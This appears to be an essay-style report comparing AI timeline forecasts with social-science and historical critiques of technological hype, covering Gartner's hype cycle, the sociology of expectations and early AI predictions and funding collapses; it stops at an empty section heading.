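# Social-theory critiques of techno-optimism and longtermism, and what past technological hype suggests for AI forecasting

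## What the terms mean and who the parties are

Historians, sociologists and philosophers have written for decades about how promises for new technology arise, who gains from them, and what becomes of them. Much of this writing criticises techno-optimism and, more recently, longtermism, a moral view about the importance of the far future. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because other writers, some hopeful and some frightened, now publish forecasts of when AI will surpass people at different kinds of work. The scholars and the forecasters mostly ask different questions about AI.

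On the forecasting side, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date (the date he thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late) from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because of test results from newer models.

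A further update by the AI Futures Project, from mid-2026, uses the simplest form of the arithmetic, starting from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and took an uplift of 20 as the level that matches the Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings ($\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$), or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028, provided nobody slows the work down. The starting figure of 2 is a judgement, and the evidence behind it ranged from 1.04 to 4. The lower number is the low end of a measurement by the testing organisation METR, which METR thought was biased downwards, and the higher is the average in a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic.

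The historian of computing Thomas Haigh compares recent AI predictions with older ones in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), a column for the magazine Communications of the ACM. He recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1960 that machines would reach general superhuman intelligence within a decade. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected it in four or five years, and Elon Musk in one or two. Haigh sees disappointment as the main theme of AI's twentieth-century history, with programs that impressed people on toy problems and then failed on practical ones. He grants that neural networks kept doing better than anyone had expected in the 2010s, but he doubts that systems that write by predicting the next word will lead to real intelligence. As part of his evidence, he altered a well-known probability puzzle in six small ways, and ChatGPT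 gave the wrong advice every time. He tested models from 2024, so the result does not carry over to later ones.

Kokotajlo's calculation uses estimates of coding uplift, while Haigh's history uses failed predictions from 1960. Neither uses the other's evidence, so it is hard to say exactly where they contradict each other. Fisher and Severini (2025) suggest where to look. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that prominent debates about AI's future are disagreements about the history and future of technological change much more than about the technology itself.

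Each side also has internal disagreements. The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks his own profession's habits can mislead here. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he complains that people who feel uncertain look for a historical parallel and find a story that consoles them, usually because somebody managed the danger in it. He rejects the popular comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, arguing that greed and financial engineering drive the present race. Forecasters disagree just as sharply. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the setting for how fast the length of tasks AI can handle will grow could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures model of the time. The AI Futures Project has since given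 most weight to the uplift method, in which that assumption matters less.

### Four outlooks

Techno-optimism is the view that technology does, or will, make the good outweigh the bad in human life. This definition closely follows *Techno-Optimism* (2022) by the philosopher John Danaher, who thought the existing debate lacked structure. His example is Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who in 2019 answered a question about climate change by saying that "you can invent your way out of any box". Strong versions of the view hold that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and that technology is enough to achieve this. Weak versions hold that the good may prevail by a slim margin, with technology as one important contributor. Danaher defends only a modest version that depends on what people choose to do.

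Peter Königs, replying to Danaher, thinks this is the wrong standard. For him, a techno-optimist need only believe that technology makes the world better, perhaps much better, and can leave open whether the world is good. Someone who thinks vaccines have improved a world that remains mostly miserable is a techno-optimist by Königs's definition but not by Danaher's. Danaher answers that an improvement to a very bad world is a poor reason for optimism. This report uses the term in Danaher's sense, but many people who use it in public probably mean something closer to Königs's.

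Techno-utopianism is the stronger belief that technology will bring about an ideal or near-ideal society. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) imagined a Boston of the year 2000 in which properly organised industry had ended want, and it inspired hundreds of political clubs in the United States. The philosopher Bernard Gendron later summarised the modern form of the belief in four linked claims: a revolution in technology is under way, growth will continue, growth will end scarcity, and the end of scarcity will end every major social evil. The last claim makes the belief utopian, and many techno-optimists would not accept it. Danaher places transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, near the utopian end of the spectrum. He notes that many of them are gloomy about the present, in which people still age and die.

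Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. The term is used mostly by critics, and few people apply it to themselves. The start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, comes about as close as anyone. Its founders' 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written" argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) compares this to the religious doctrine of predestination and replies that people can steer which technologies arrive first. Danaher also counts as determinism a milder view that is much easier to believe, that at least some of the processes of technological development lie beyond human control.

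Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one. Suppose a donor can either buy mosquito nets, which save lives this year, or pay for research on preventing a pandemic that might kill everyone. A longtermist will lean towards the research, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. Longtermists call such a danger an existential risk, meaning one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

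People combine these outlooks in ways that may surprise a newcomer. Someone who believes that nobody can stop a technology may think it will save us or that it will kill us. Many longtermists expect great things from technology if humanity survives it, but devote their careers to the risk that humanity won't.

### How the scholars work

Social theory offers general accounts of how societies hold together and change. The humanities include history, literature and philosophy. Science and technology studies (STS) is an academic field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another, and it borrows its methods from the other two. Its researchers read archived letters, grant proposals and minutes, and interview engineers, investors and officials. Some do ethnography, which means spending months among the people they study. In the 1970s, the sociologist Bruno Latour spent nearly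 two years in a Californian laboratory, watching how scientists turned instrument readings into published facts.

The critics also read texts closely. Haigh compares how AI textbooks begin. A 1963 anthology used in early courses opened with Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook opened with the aim of making computers more useful, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook offered a definition that avoided the philosophy. Textbooks had dropped talk of human-like intelligence once the early predictions became an embarrassment. It came back with the phrase artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) examines the 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence". They called it a "conjecture"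 that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. On Bender's reading, that word let them carry on as if the point were settled without arguing for it.

In *Just Out of Our Reach*, the historian of ideas Jenny Andersson (2024) writes that twentieth-century social theory approached the future mainly as a problem of action and opposed prophecy and supposed laws of development. Much recent research studies "future making", or how people and institutions produce expectations and plans. One of her examples is Liliana Doganova's work on discounting, which means counting future costs for less than present ones. In Andersson's summary, climate models that use discounting keep shifting today's burden onto people in the future. Andersson thinks societies seldom fail the future because they lack knowledge. More often, they know a good deal but can't agree to act on it. She also criticizes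 fellow scholars for dividing the subject among history, sociology and philosophy.

A forecaster starts from the ignorance that Andersson plays down and produces a date or a probability, which can eventually be checked against what happened. A moral philosopher produces an argument whose premises a reader can accept or deny. Danaher, for example, says that any case for techno-optimism needs a claim about the facts, a list of values, a judgement that the good prevails by those values, and a claim that technology plays a key part in this. He then goes through the objections to each. A historian or sociologist produces an account of how particular people came to expect something and what they did as a result. Such accounts rarely include a date by which they can be judged right or wrong, which is one reason forecasters find them hard to use.

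### Two communities that worry about AI

The AI-risk community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It took shape around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring about superhuman AI. He then came to believe that such AI would be deadly unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers worked on both longtermism and existential risk until it closed in 2024. (Andersson mentions the institute's longtermism in passing, as a perversion of the idea of caring for future generations.) Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, supplied early funding. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts, many of them senior managers, signed a one-sentence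 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The AI ethics community works mainly on accountability and on bias and other harms of AI systems in use. It grew during the 2010s out of computer science, law and STS, and from 2014 its researchers met at a series of workshops on fairness and accountability in machine learning. The community became widely known through a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to about 35 per cent for darker-skinned women and below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them.

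The two communities have a strained relationship, and they are not the only parties to the debate. Accelerationists want AI sooner and regard most regulation as a threat. Some critics belong to no particular camp. David Karpf, a professor who writes on the history of digital futures, considers himself a firm sceptic, but in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) he accepts that AI coding tools have made real progress and that programmers with good judgement find them useful. He calls the grand AI future vaporware, the industry's term for a product that a company announces and never delivers.

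### True, believed, useful

A claim such as "AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone by 2028" raises three questions: whether it is true, why people believe it, and who benefits from the belief. Writers on all sides mix these questions, often within a single sentence, although each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the claim is true depends on what AI systems can do and how fast they improve, which we can learn by measuring them and, eventually, by waiting to see what happens. It also depends on what the claim means. Karpf retells the story of a journalist who tried to live for two days without AI and found it nearly impossible, since spam filters and the electricity grid use machine learning. Karpf observes that giving up only chatbots and other generative AI would have been trivially easy. "AI is everywhere" is therefore true only under the broader definition of AI. A milestone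 like the Automated Coder is appealing partly because it is an attempt to define in advance what counts.

Why people believe a claim depends on their training, experience, institutions and the company they keep. Dotson (2015), writing in an STS journal, asks which social processes lead people to think a technology obligatory or unavoidable. Doubt can have social causes too. Danaher cites the suggestion that pessimism is simply fashionable among intellectuals, who do not find optimism respectable. If so, fashion explains some of the scepticism about AI, but this does not show that any of it is mistaken.

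To ask whom a belief serves is to ask who gains money, status or power from it. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. It grouped the diverse problems McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to work on, appealed to their funder, and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. She thinks the term still works as marketing because it suggests that a single technology folds proteins, plays chess and writes prose. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, compares today's talk of an approaching "Intelligence Age" with similar talk from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970. Hong adds that one narrow elite promotes both the hopeful and the apocalyptic versions, which share a fantasy of technology moving in a straight, unstoppable line. Hong may well have grounds for saying both that an elite promotes this picture and that it is a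 fantasy, but the first claim is about interests and the second is about technology, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A belief can be true and still serve someone's interests or ruin the people who act on it. Haigh's examples are railways and the internet. Railways did transform the United States, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet mattered, and in March 2000 they briefly made Cisco, which sold networking equipment, the most valuable company in the world. By the time Haigh wrote, Cisco had dropped out of the top fifty, although its sales and profits had grown.

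The questions overlap in places. If an executive would have announced that AGI was near regardless of the laboratory results, the announcement is not evidence about AGI. That removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that it is false. Beliefs about technology can also help make themselves true, as when investors who trust a forecast pay for the computers that bring it about. A branch of STS called the sociology of expectations mainly studies such effects.

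### How the cases were picked

This report counts a promise, warning or doctrine as a case only if it appeared in a published text with a known date and someone later answered it in print or checked it. Early AI research, the dot-com boom, nanotechnology and the recent talk of AGI qualify as episodes of promise. Longtermism and the charge that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics qualify as doctrines with critics. Two more cases concern ideas about hype and the quarrel between the communities.

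Choosing cases this way introduces a bias, because episodes of hype become famous partly because they ended badly, and few people write histories of promises that came true on schedule. The share of failures among famous episodes is therefore a poor guide to the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. The remaining two cases partly correct for this bias by using collections of old forecasts that researchers scored whether or not the forecasts came true. These collections still include only predictions that someone thought worth writing down.

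## The Gartner hype cycle and the sociology of expectations

Hype is a collective rise in attention and promises that runs ahead of what a technology has been shown to do. The best-known model of it is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy. Gartner's analysts have since placed nearly 2,000 technologies on more than a hundred different charts with the same curve. Journalists and investors often borrow its vocabulary. Saying that AI has entered the "trough of disillusionment" implies that it will recover, because a recovery comes next on Fenn's curve.

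Researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied similar booms and slumps. They doubt that one curve fits them all, and they focus more on the commitments that promises create.

### The curve, phase by phase

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe each phase by what a buyer or investor would see at the time. The curve starts with a technology trigger, such as a laboratory breakthrough or public demonstration, which attracts interest when there is usually nothing to buy. Press coverage grows and the first products appear, expensive and awkward to use. (In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip eventually to cost about $5.) At the peak of inflated expectations, start-ups enter the market to profit from the attention. Many companies look into the technology, but few act. Then early customers push the products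 to their limits, faults become apparent and the press turns hostile.

In the trough of disillusionment, suppliers merge or fail and reporters lose interest. The survivors keep improving their products, and some early customers find a use for them. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products arrive and buyers learn what the technology is good for. When the slope begins, often well under 5 per cent of the potential market has adopted the technology. At around 30 per cent adoption, it reaches the plateau of productivity, where adoption grows fastest and cautious companies buy. Fenn named the stages with John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* in mind, in which the pilgrim sinks into the Slough of Despond but still reaches the Celestial City, much as the technology on the chart reaches its plateau after the trough.

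A "normal" technology takes five to eight years to move through the hype cycle, according to Linden and Fenn. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Long-fuse" technologies such as AI may take one or two decades. Fenn's co-author Mark Raskino gives a longer range, 10 to 30 years, in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*.

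No formula determines a technology's position on the hype cycle, although Gartner calls the chart "an objective map". Its analysts do look at data, including stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times. But one analyst told sociologists that the final placement was a "judgment call". Each technology may have its own analyst, who has to defend its position against colleagues, and the haggling over one large chart involved about 400 people. Another analyst said that less experienced colleagues tended to move technologies along every year, sometimes without real evidence that anything had changed.

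The hype cycle's line also measures different things at different points. Linden and Fenn explain that hype mostly determines a technology's position early on and that maturity matters more later. In effect, Fenn joined a bell curve of enthusiasm to an S-shaped curve of performance, and nobody has said how to convert media coverage into performance so that both fit on one scale. The vertical axis was labelled "visibility" in 2003 and "expectations" in other versions, but these are different things, since people can talk a great deal about a technology from which they expect very little.

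### What became of the technologies on the charts

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it, they also counted news articles and search requests as a measure of attention independent of Gartner's analysts. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Three technologies from one industry are a small test of the curve, but the criticism of the method applies to any chart that analysts fill in by judgement.

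Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They thought the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery was worth keeping, though not necessarily the hype cycle itself. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and saw some benefits in the model, but still called for a mathematical version supported by evidence.

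*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) traces what became of the technologies on Gartner's main chart, the one for emerging technologies. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, wrote it after finding no existing retrospective, and his firm, Icon Ventures, concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well". The chart had by then listed more than 200 technologies. Mullany found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved along the curve more or less as drawn. Over 50 appeared in only one year. Among those that Gartner tracked for longer, about a fifth became obsolete before they caught on. Some of the most important technologies in business computing, such as the virtualisation software that lets one server do the work of several, hardly featured.

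The count of one-year appearances probably overstates the failures, since analysts rename, split and merge their categories. Linden and Fenn give the example of machine learning and statistical regression, which merged into "data mining" in the 1990s. The omissions are harder to excuse. One Gartner analyst recalled dismissing the potential of the smartphone and leaving it off the chart.

The Economist extended Mullany's work using more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. If the technologies that recover are the same ones that complete the sequence, only about half of all technologies ever enter the trough ($0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5$). Many of the others become widely used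 without these swings in expectations. Someone who knows only that a technology is in the trough should therefore bet modestly against its recovery, even though Gartner's curve shows recovery as the next stage.

Defenders of the curve can point to the exceptions Gartner allows, but these are so broad that hardly any history could count against the model. Linden and Fenn describe "phoenix" technologies, which cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. They include AI among these, which fits its history of slumps known as AI winters. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few buyers. Others go extinct when a rival overtakes them, or survive only as a feature of another product. These observations are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment".

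Generative AI is a recent test of the hype cycle. In August 2024, the day after the American stock market's biggest fall in two years, Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had placed generative AI past the peak and on its way to the trough. Fortune warned that if this was right, investment could dry up and start-ups could fail. In a passage headed "Generative AI in the Trough", Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says that AI technologies are moving quickly along the curve, partly because of the money invested in them. Yet a later article, The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, twice as many as that February, and that technology giants were still spending vast sums on data centres. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes an analysis of public data in which researchers found that AI's popularity was growing.

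This trough does not fit Linden and Fenn's own indicators well. In a trough, the press should have lost interest and fewer than 5% of potential users should have adopted the technology, but 800 million people is about a tenth of humanity. Gartner would presumably reply that its clients are companies. John Lovelock, the Gartner analyst whom The Economist quotes, was talking about bosses frustrated by slow progress inside their firms, and Gartner says of its latest AI chart that worries have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. That disappointment may well be real, but "trough" then describes the mood of corporate buyers, which was a poor guide to usage and investment, the things Fortune's readers would have wanted to know about.

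### Why hypes fall differently

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, set out to explain why real hypes take several shapes rather than the single one in Gartner's curve. They tracked expectations at more than one level in case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, which differ in the type of technology and in the setting where people would use it. They found that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that the interplay between the levels affects how well a field copes with disappointment.

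Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard distinguished three levels of expectations in 2010. Expectations about a particular project change quickly, while those about a whole field last longer. Beliefs about what society needs the technology for last longest. A field can survive the collapse of a project if people still believe in the field.

The three histories fit this explanation. Internet telephony needed little new science and was supported by a broader belief that all communication would move to the internet, so the failure of one supplier did no lasting harm. Gene therapy had a much worse setback in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in a trial in Pennsylvania. But the hope of treating inherited disease at its source remained, and patients often had no alternative. European regulators approved a first gene therapy in 2012, and American regulators followed in 2017.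 High-temperature superconductors, ceramics that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials, led people to predict levitating trains in 1987. But the ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire, and electricity companies already had cables that worked. Research continued for specialised uses after the public excitement faded.

Three cases are enough to show that the shapes of hype differ, but too few to establish which cause matters most, and van Lente and colleagues call their work a first step towards a theory. Bakker and Budde's study of hydrogen cars, *Technological hype and disappointment*, gives them some support. It found that hype moved companies into a race from a waiting game, in which each holds back until another moves. Disappointment did the most damage where high expectations had not yet led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

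### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente's 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, examined how an expectation turns into a commitment. Researchers in the field often illustrate the process with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years.

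The process begins when somebody makes a promise broad enough to interest people outside the laboratory, for instance that ever-denser chips will make computing cheap. Funders and managers who accept it supply money and a few years in which nobody demands finished products. In return they want to know what will happen next, so the researchers have to break the promise down into tasks, many of which fall to other people. A denser chip needs finer printing equipment, purer chemicals and new design software, so the original promise becomes a set of requirements for suppliers. In the 1990s the chip industry wrote these requirements into shared roadmaps with dates.

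By this stage, private doubts make little difference. A chip maker that suspects the next doubling will come late still has to prepare for it, because its competitors are preparing and its customers have designed products around it. Engineers have trained for the work, and companies have built factories that have no other use. People compare progress with the milestones, and a field that meets them gains the credibility to make a bigger promise. After a shortfall, people revise the date, reinterpret the promise or withdraw, and the cycle starts again.

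Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente gathered this kind of research in a 2006 article, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They call expectations "performative" because they guide work and attract investment. They also observe that early promises tend to play down the organisational and cultural conditions that success depends on, which helps explain why so many of these promises disappoint.

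The mechanism offers one answer to Dotson's question about how people come to see a technology as unavoidable, because each company can feel that it has no choice even though the companies are making the choice collectively. It also explains why bad press may do little harm to a field with factories and long contracts but destroy one that has only publicity. The mechanism has limits, since commitment did not make superconducting ceramics easy to draw into wire. Sociologists also tend to reconstruct the steps afterwards, often from cases in which the promise took hold. It is hard to say how much more slowly chips would have improved if Moore had not made his prediction.

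Belief in a promise also varies with a person's distance from the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this while writing *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. Outsiders, such as opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons, also had doubts. The most confident people were those in between, who were committed to the programme and used the figures without having seen how the engineers arrived at them. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough" (unrelated to Gartner's trough) because uncertainty dips in the middle when plotted against distance.

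If the pattern is general, a forecaster should discount the confidence of executives and investors and ask the engineers. But MacKenzie offered it only as a rough pattern, and the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found in 2005 that it did not fit climate science very well. Some climate modelers were less alert to their models' faults than colleagues who worked with observations. One of Gartner's analysts similarly admitted that it is human nature to think whatever you study is more advanced than it is. People close to a technology know more about its defects but are often fonder of it, so they could be either too confident or not confident enough.

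### How firms learned to manage hype

Some scholars now propose "hype studies" as a field of its own. They would study how people make, judge and act on a promise without first deciding whether it is true or false, whereas many writers treat hype as a synonym for deception. Much of the evidence so far comes from interviewing technology analysts and observing them over long periods.

*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter from this research, distinguishes "hype in the wild" from "tamed hype". An entrepreneur who announces a revolution to the public produces the wild kind and seldom has to answer for it. Hype becomes tame when a start-up takes the same claim to a Gartner analyst, who asks for reasons and compares it with rival claims. Fenn's chart was an early tool for taming hype. Her initial message was "buyer beware", although she also warned that waiting too long could threaten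 a company's survival. Over the years, the emphasis moved towards using hype. Gartner asks clients whether they are "Type A" (aggressive), B or C (conservative), and a Type A company may see the trough as a good time to adopt a technology before its competitors do.

Technology suppliers have adapted to Gartner's assessments and now help to shape them. They employ analyst-relations specialists who coach them on how to present their promises, and start-ups learn to look like the firms that Gartner names "Cool Vendors". Unmanaged hype also persists alongside the kind that analysts help to manage. Some scholars use the term "deep hype" for promises set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now.

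It is unclear whether taming hype makes promises more reliable. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* argues that analysts cannot verify promises but can make informed judgements about which are more likely to come true. The interviews are good evidence of how analysts work, but not of how often they are right, and Mullany's tally is discouraging on that point. The chapter also concedes that the extent to which companies now use hype to make decisions "remains to be demonstrated empirically".

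The charts' influence also makes them harder to test. Investors watch for changes in them, and a trade journalist wrote in 2014 that a placement could help decide whether a sector succeeds or fails. If funders abandon a technology because Gartner has put it on the downward slope, its failure will look like a successful prediction.

### What a forecaster can take from the curve

The curve is reasonable advice for buyers. Linden and Fenn's main lesson is that a company should neither buy a technology because everyone is excited about it nor ignore it because everyone is disappointed. Haigh's account of the railways and Cisco supports both parts of this advice.

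Gartner says that its method shows how a technology "will evolve over time". To predict that from the curve, a forecaster would need to know where on it the technology stands, and the crucial positions become clear only in hindsight. In its first year, a slide into the trough looks just like the start of a permanent decline. Gartner's charts also estimate how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau. Anyone can check these estimates later, as researchers have done with other dated forecasts, but the estimates come from Gartner's analysts rather than from the curve.

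The curve seems plausible largely because of survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that lasted. Suppose that ten technologies fall into the trough and four climb out, as The Economist's figures suggest. Twenty years later, a writer who traces the history of the technologies in use will find four stories of early excitement, disappointment and eventual success. She is unlikely to look up the other six, because nobody uses them, so recovery will appear to follow disappointment every time rather than in 40 per cent of cases.

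Old charts partly remedy this because they record technologies that later failed. They still omit whatever the analysts overlooked, so a base rate taken from them covers only technologies that Gartner thought worth listing. To apply that rate to AI, a forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar. Linden and Fenn's report includes the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists and ended up in niche uses. Speech recognition was on the first chart, in 1995. According to Machine Learning Times, people then thought it was almost ready, but it took decades longer to mature. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the technology during those decades or to plan a business around the original date.

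Forecasters do better to track separately the press attention, investment, performance and adoption that Fenn's curve combines. These can move in different directions, as they did for generative AI after 2024, and each has its own measurements. Van Lente's mechanism suggests also tracking who has built or signed something they cannot easily abandon. Such commitments make work more likely to continue through a bad year, but they are weak evidence that it will succeed.

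## Early artificial intelligence and Hubert Dreyfus's critique

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon also made four predictions for the next ten years, none of which came true in time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the predictions as an opening to attack the whole field of AI. Many AI researchers resented his attack, but few answered it.

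### Four predictions for 1967

Simon had some grounds for confidence. He and Newell, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising steps without guaranteeing a solution. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints passages in which Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". He nevertheless predicted that by late 1967 a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics judged to have considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then be computer programs, or statements about how such programs behave.

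The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon acknowledged that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

The theorem is harder to date, because people can disagree about what counts as important or as a discovery. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but two mathematicians had devised the proof. A better candidate is 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s. AI systems have since proved results whose importance nobody disputes.

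The music prediction has no clear date of fulfillment. A computer in Illinois was already composing in 1957, and in 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach, but critics never agreed on a verdict. The psychology prediction failed. Psychologists borrowed the computer's vocabulary of storage and processing, but most of them never wrote their theories as programs. Simon continued to regard his own programs as psychological theories, a claim that the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe as bold for almost anyone else.

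In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again. He was right that machines would do most of what he predicted, which many of his critics doubted, but his date for chess was thirty years too early.

Some other famous predictions of the period are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to many of the originals while studying early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his best-known sentence, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, rather than the decade that Haigh mentions. The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, and Simon expected them to keep quite a few. In 1970 Life magazine quoted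 Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence within eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has so many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", that he deserves some benefit of the doubt. However, he did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

### ALPAC and Lighthill

Machine translation was the first area of early AI to lose its funding. By the mid-1960s, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it over ten years, according to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Programs could look up words one at a time, but they could not use context to choose among the meanings of an ambiguous word. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and had not noticed that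 these were the easy ones.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It also found that human translators were cheaper and in good supply. The committee recommended continued support for basic research on language, but the government cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had asked Minsky at a 1961 panel discussion how long he would have to wait for computers to do what Minsky was betting they eventually would.

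Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but criticized the work meant to connect the two, mainly general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs. He wrote that most researchers confessed to a pronounced feeling of disappointment. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number of possibilities grows as a problem gets larger.

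A method that works easily on a small problem can be useless on one that seems only slightly harder. By the round figures in Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead means examining $30^6$, or 729 million, sequences. In checkers, with about seven legal moves, the number is $7^6$, or fewer than 120,000.

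After Lighthill's report, the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The Pentagon's research agency also cut its AI funding around the same time, after Congress told it to favour work with a military purpose.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, a more modest product built from specialists' if-then rules. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and saved about $10 million a year. AI industry sales rose from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

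Governments also invested in AI. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response. Britain's Alvey programme, worth about £350 million including industry's share, restored the funding the government had cut after the Lighthill report. The Japanese government had spent roughly $400 million by the time its project wound down in 1992. The project's researchers had built working parallel computers for logical reasoning, but ordinary commercial machines had improved faster, and few companies wanted the software, which the government offered for free.

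The expert-systems market had weakened by then. Around 1987, sales of the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed because general-purpose workstations could do the same job more cheaply. The larger systems had thousands of rules, and changing one could stop others from working properly. Companies kept many of the useful programs but stopped calling them AI.

### How general were the winters?

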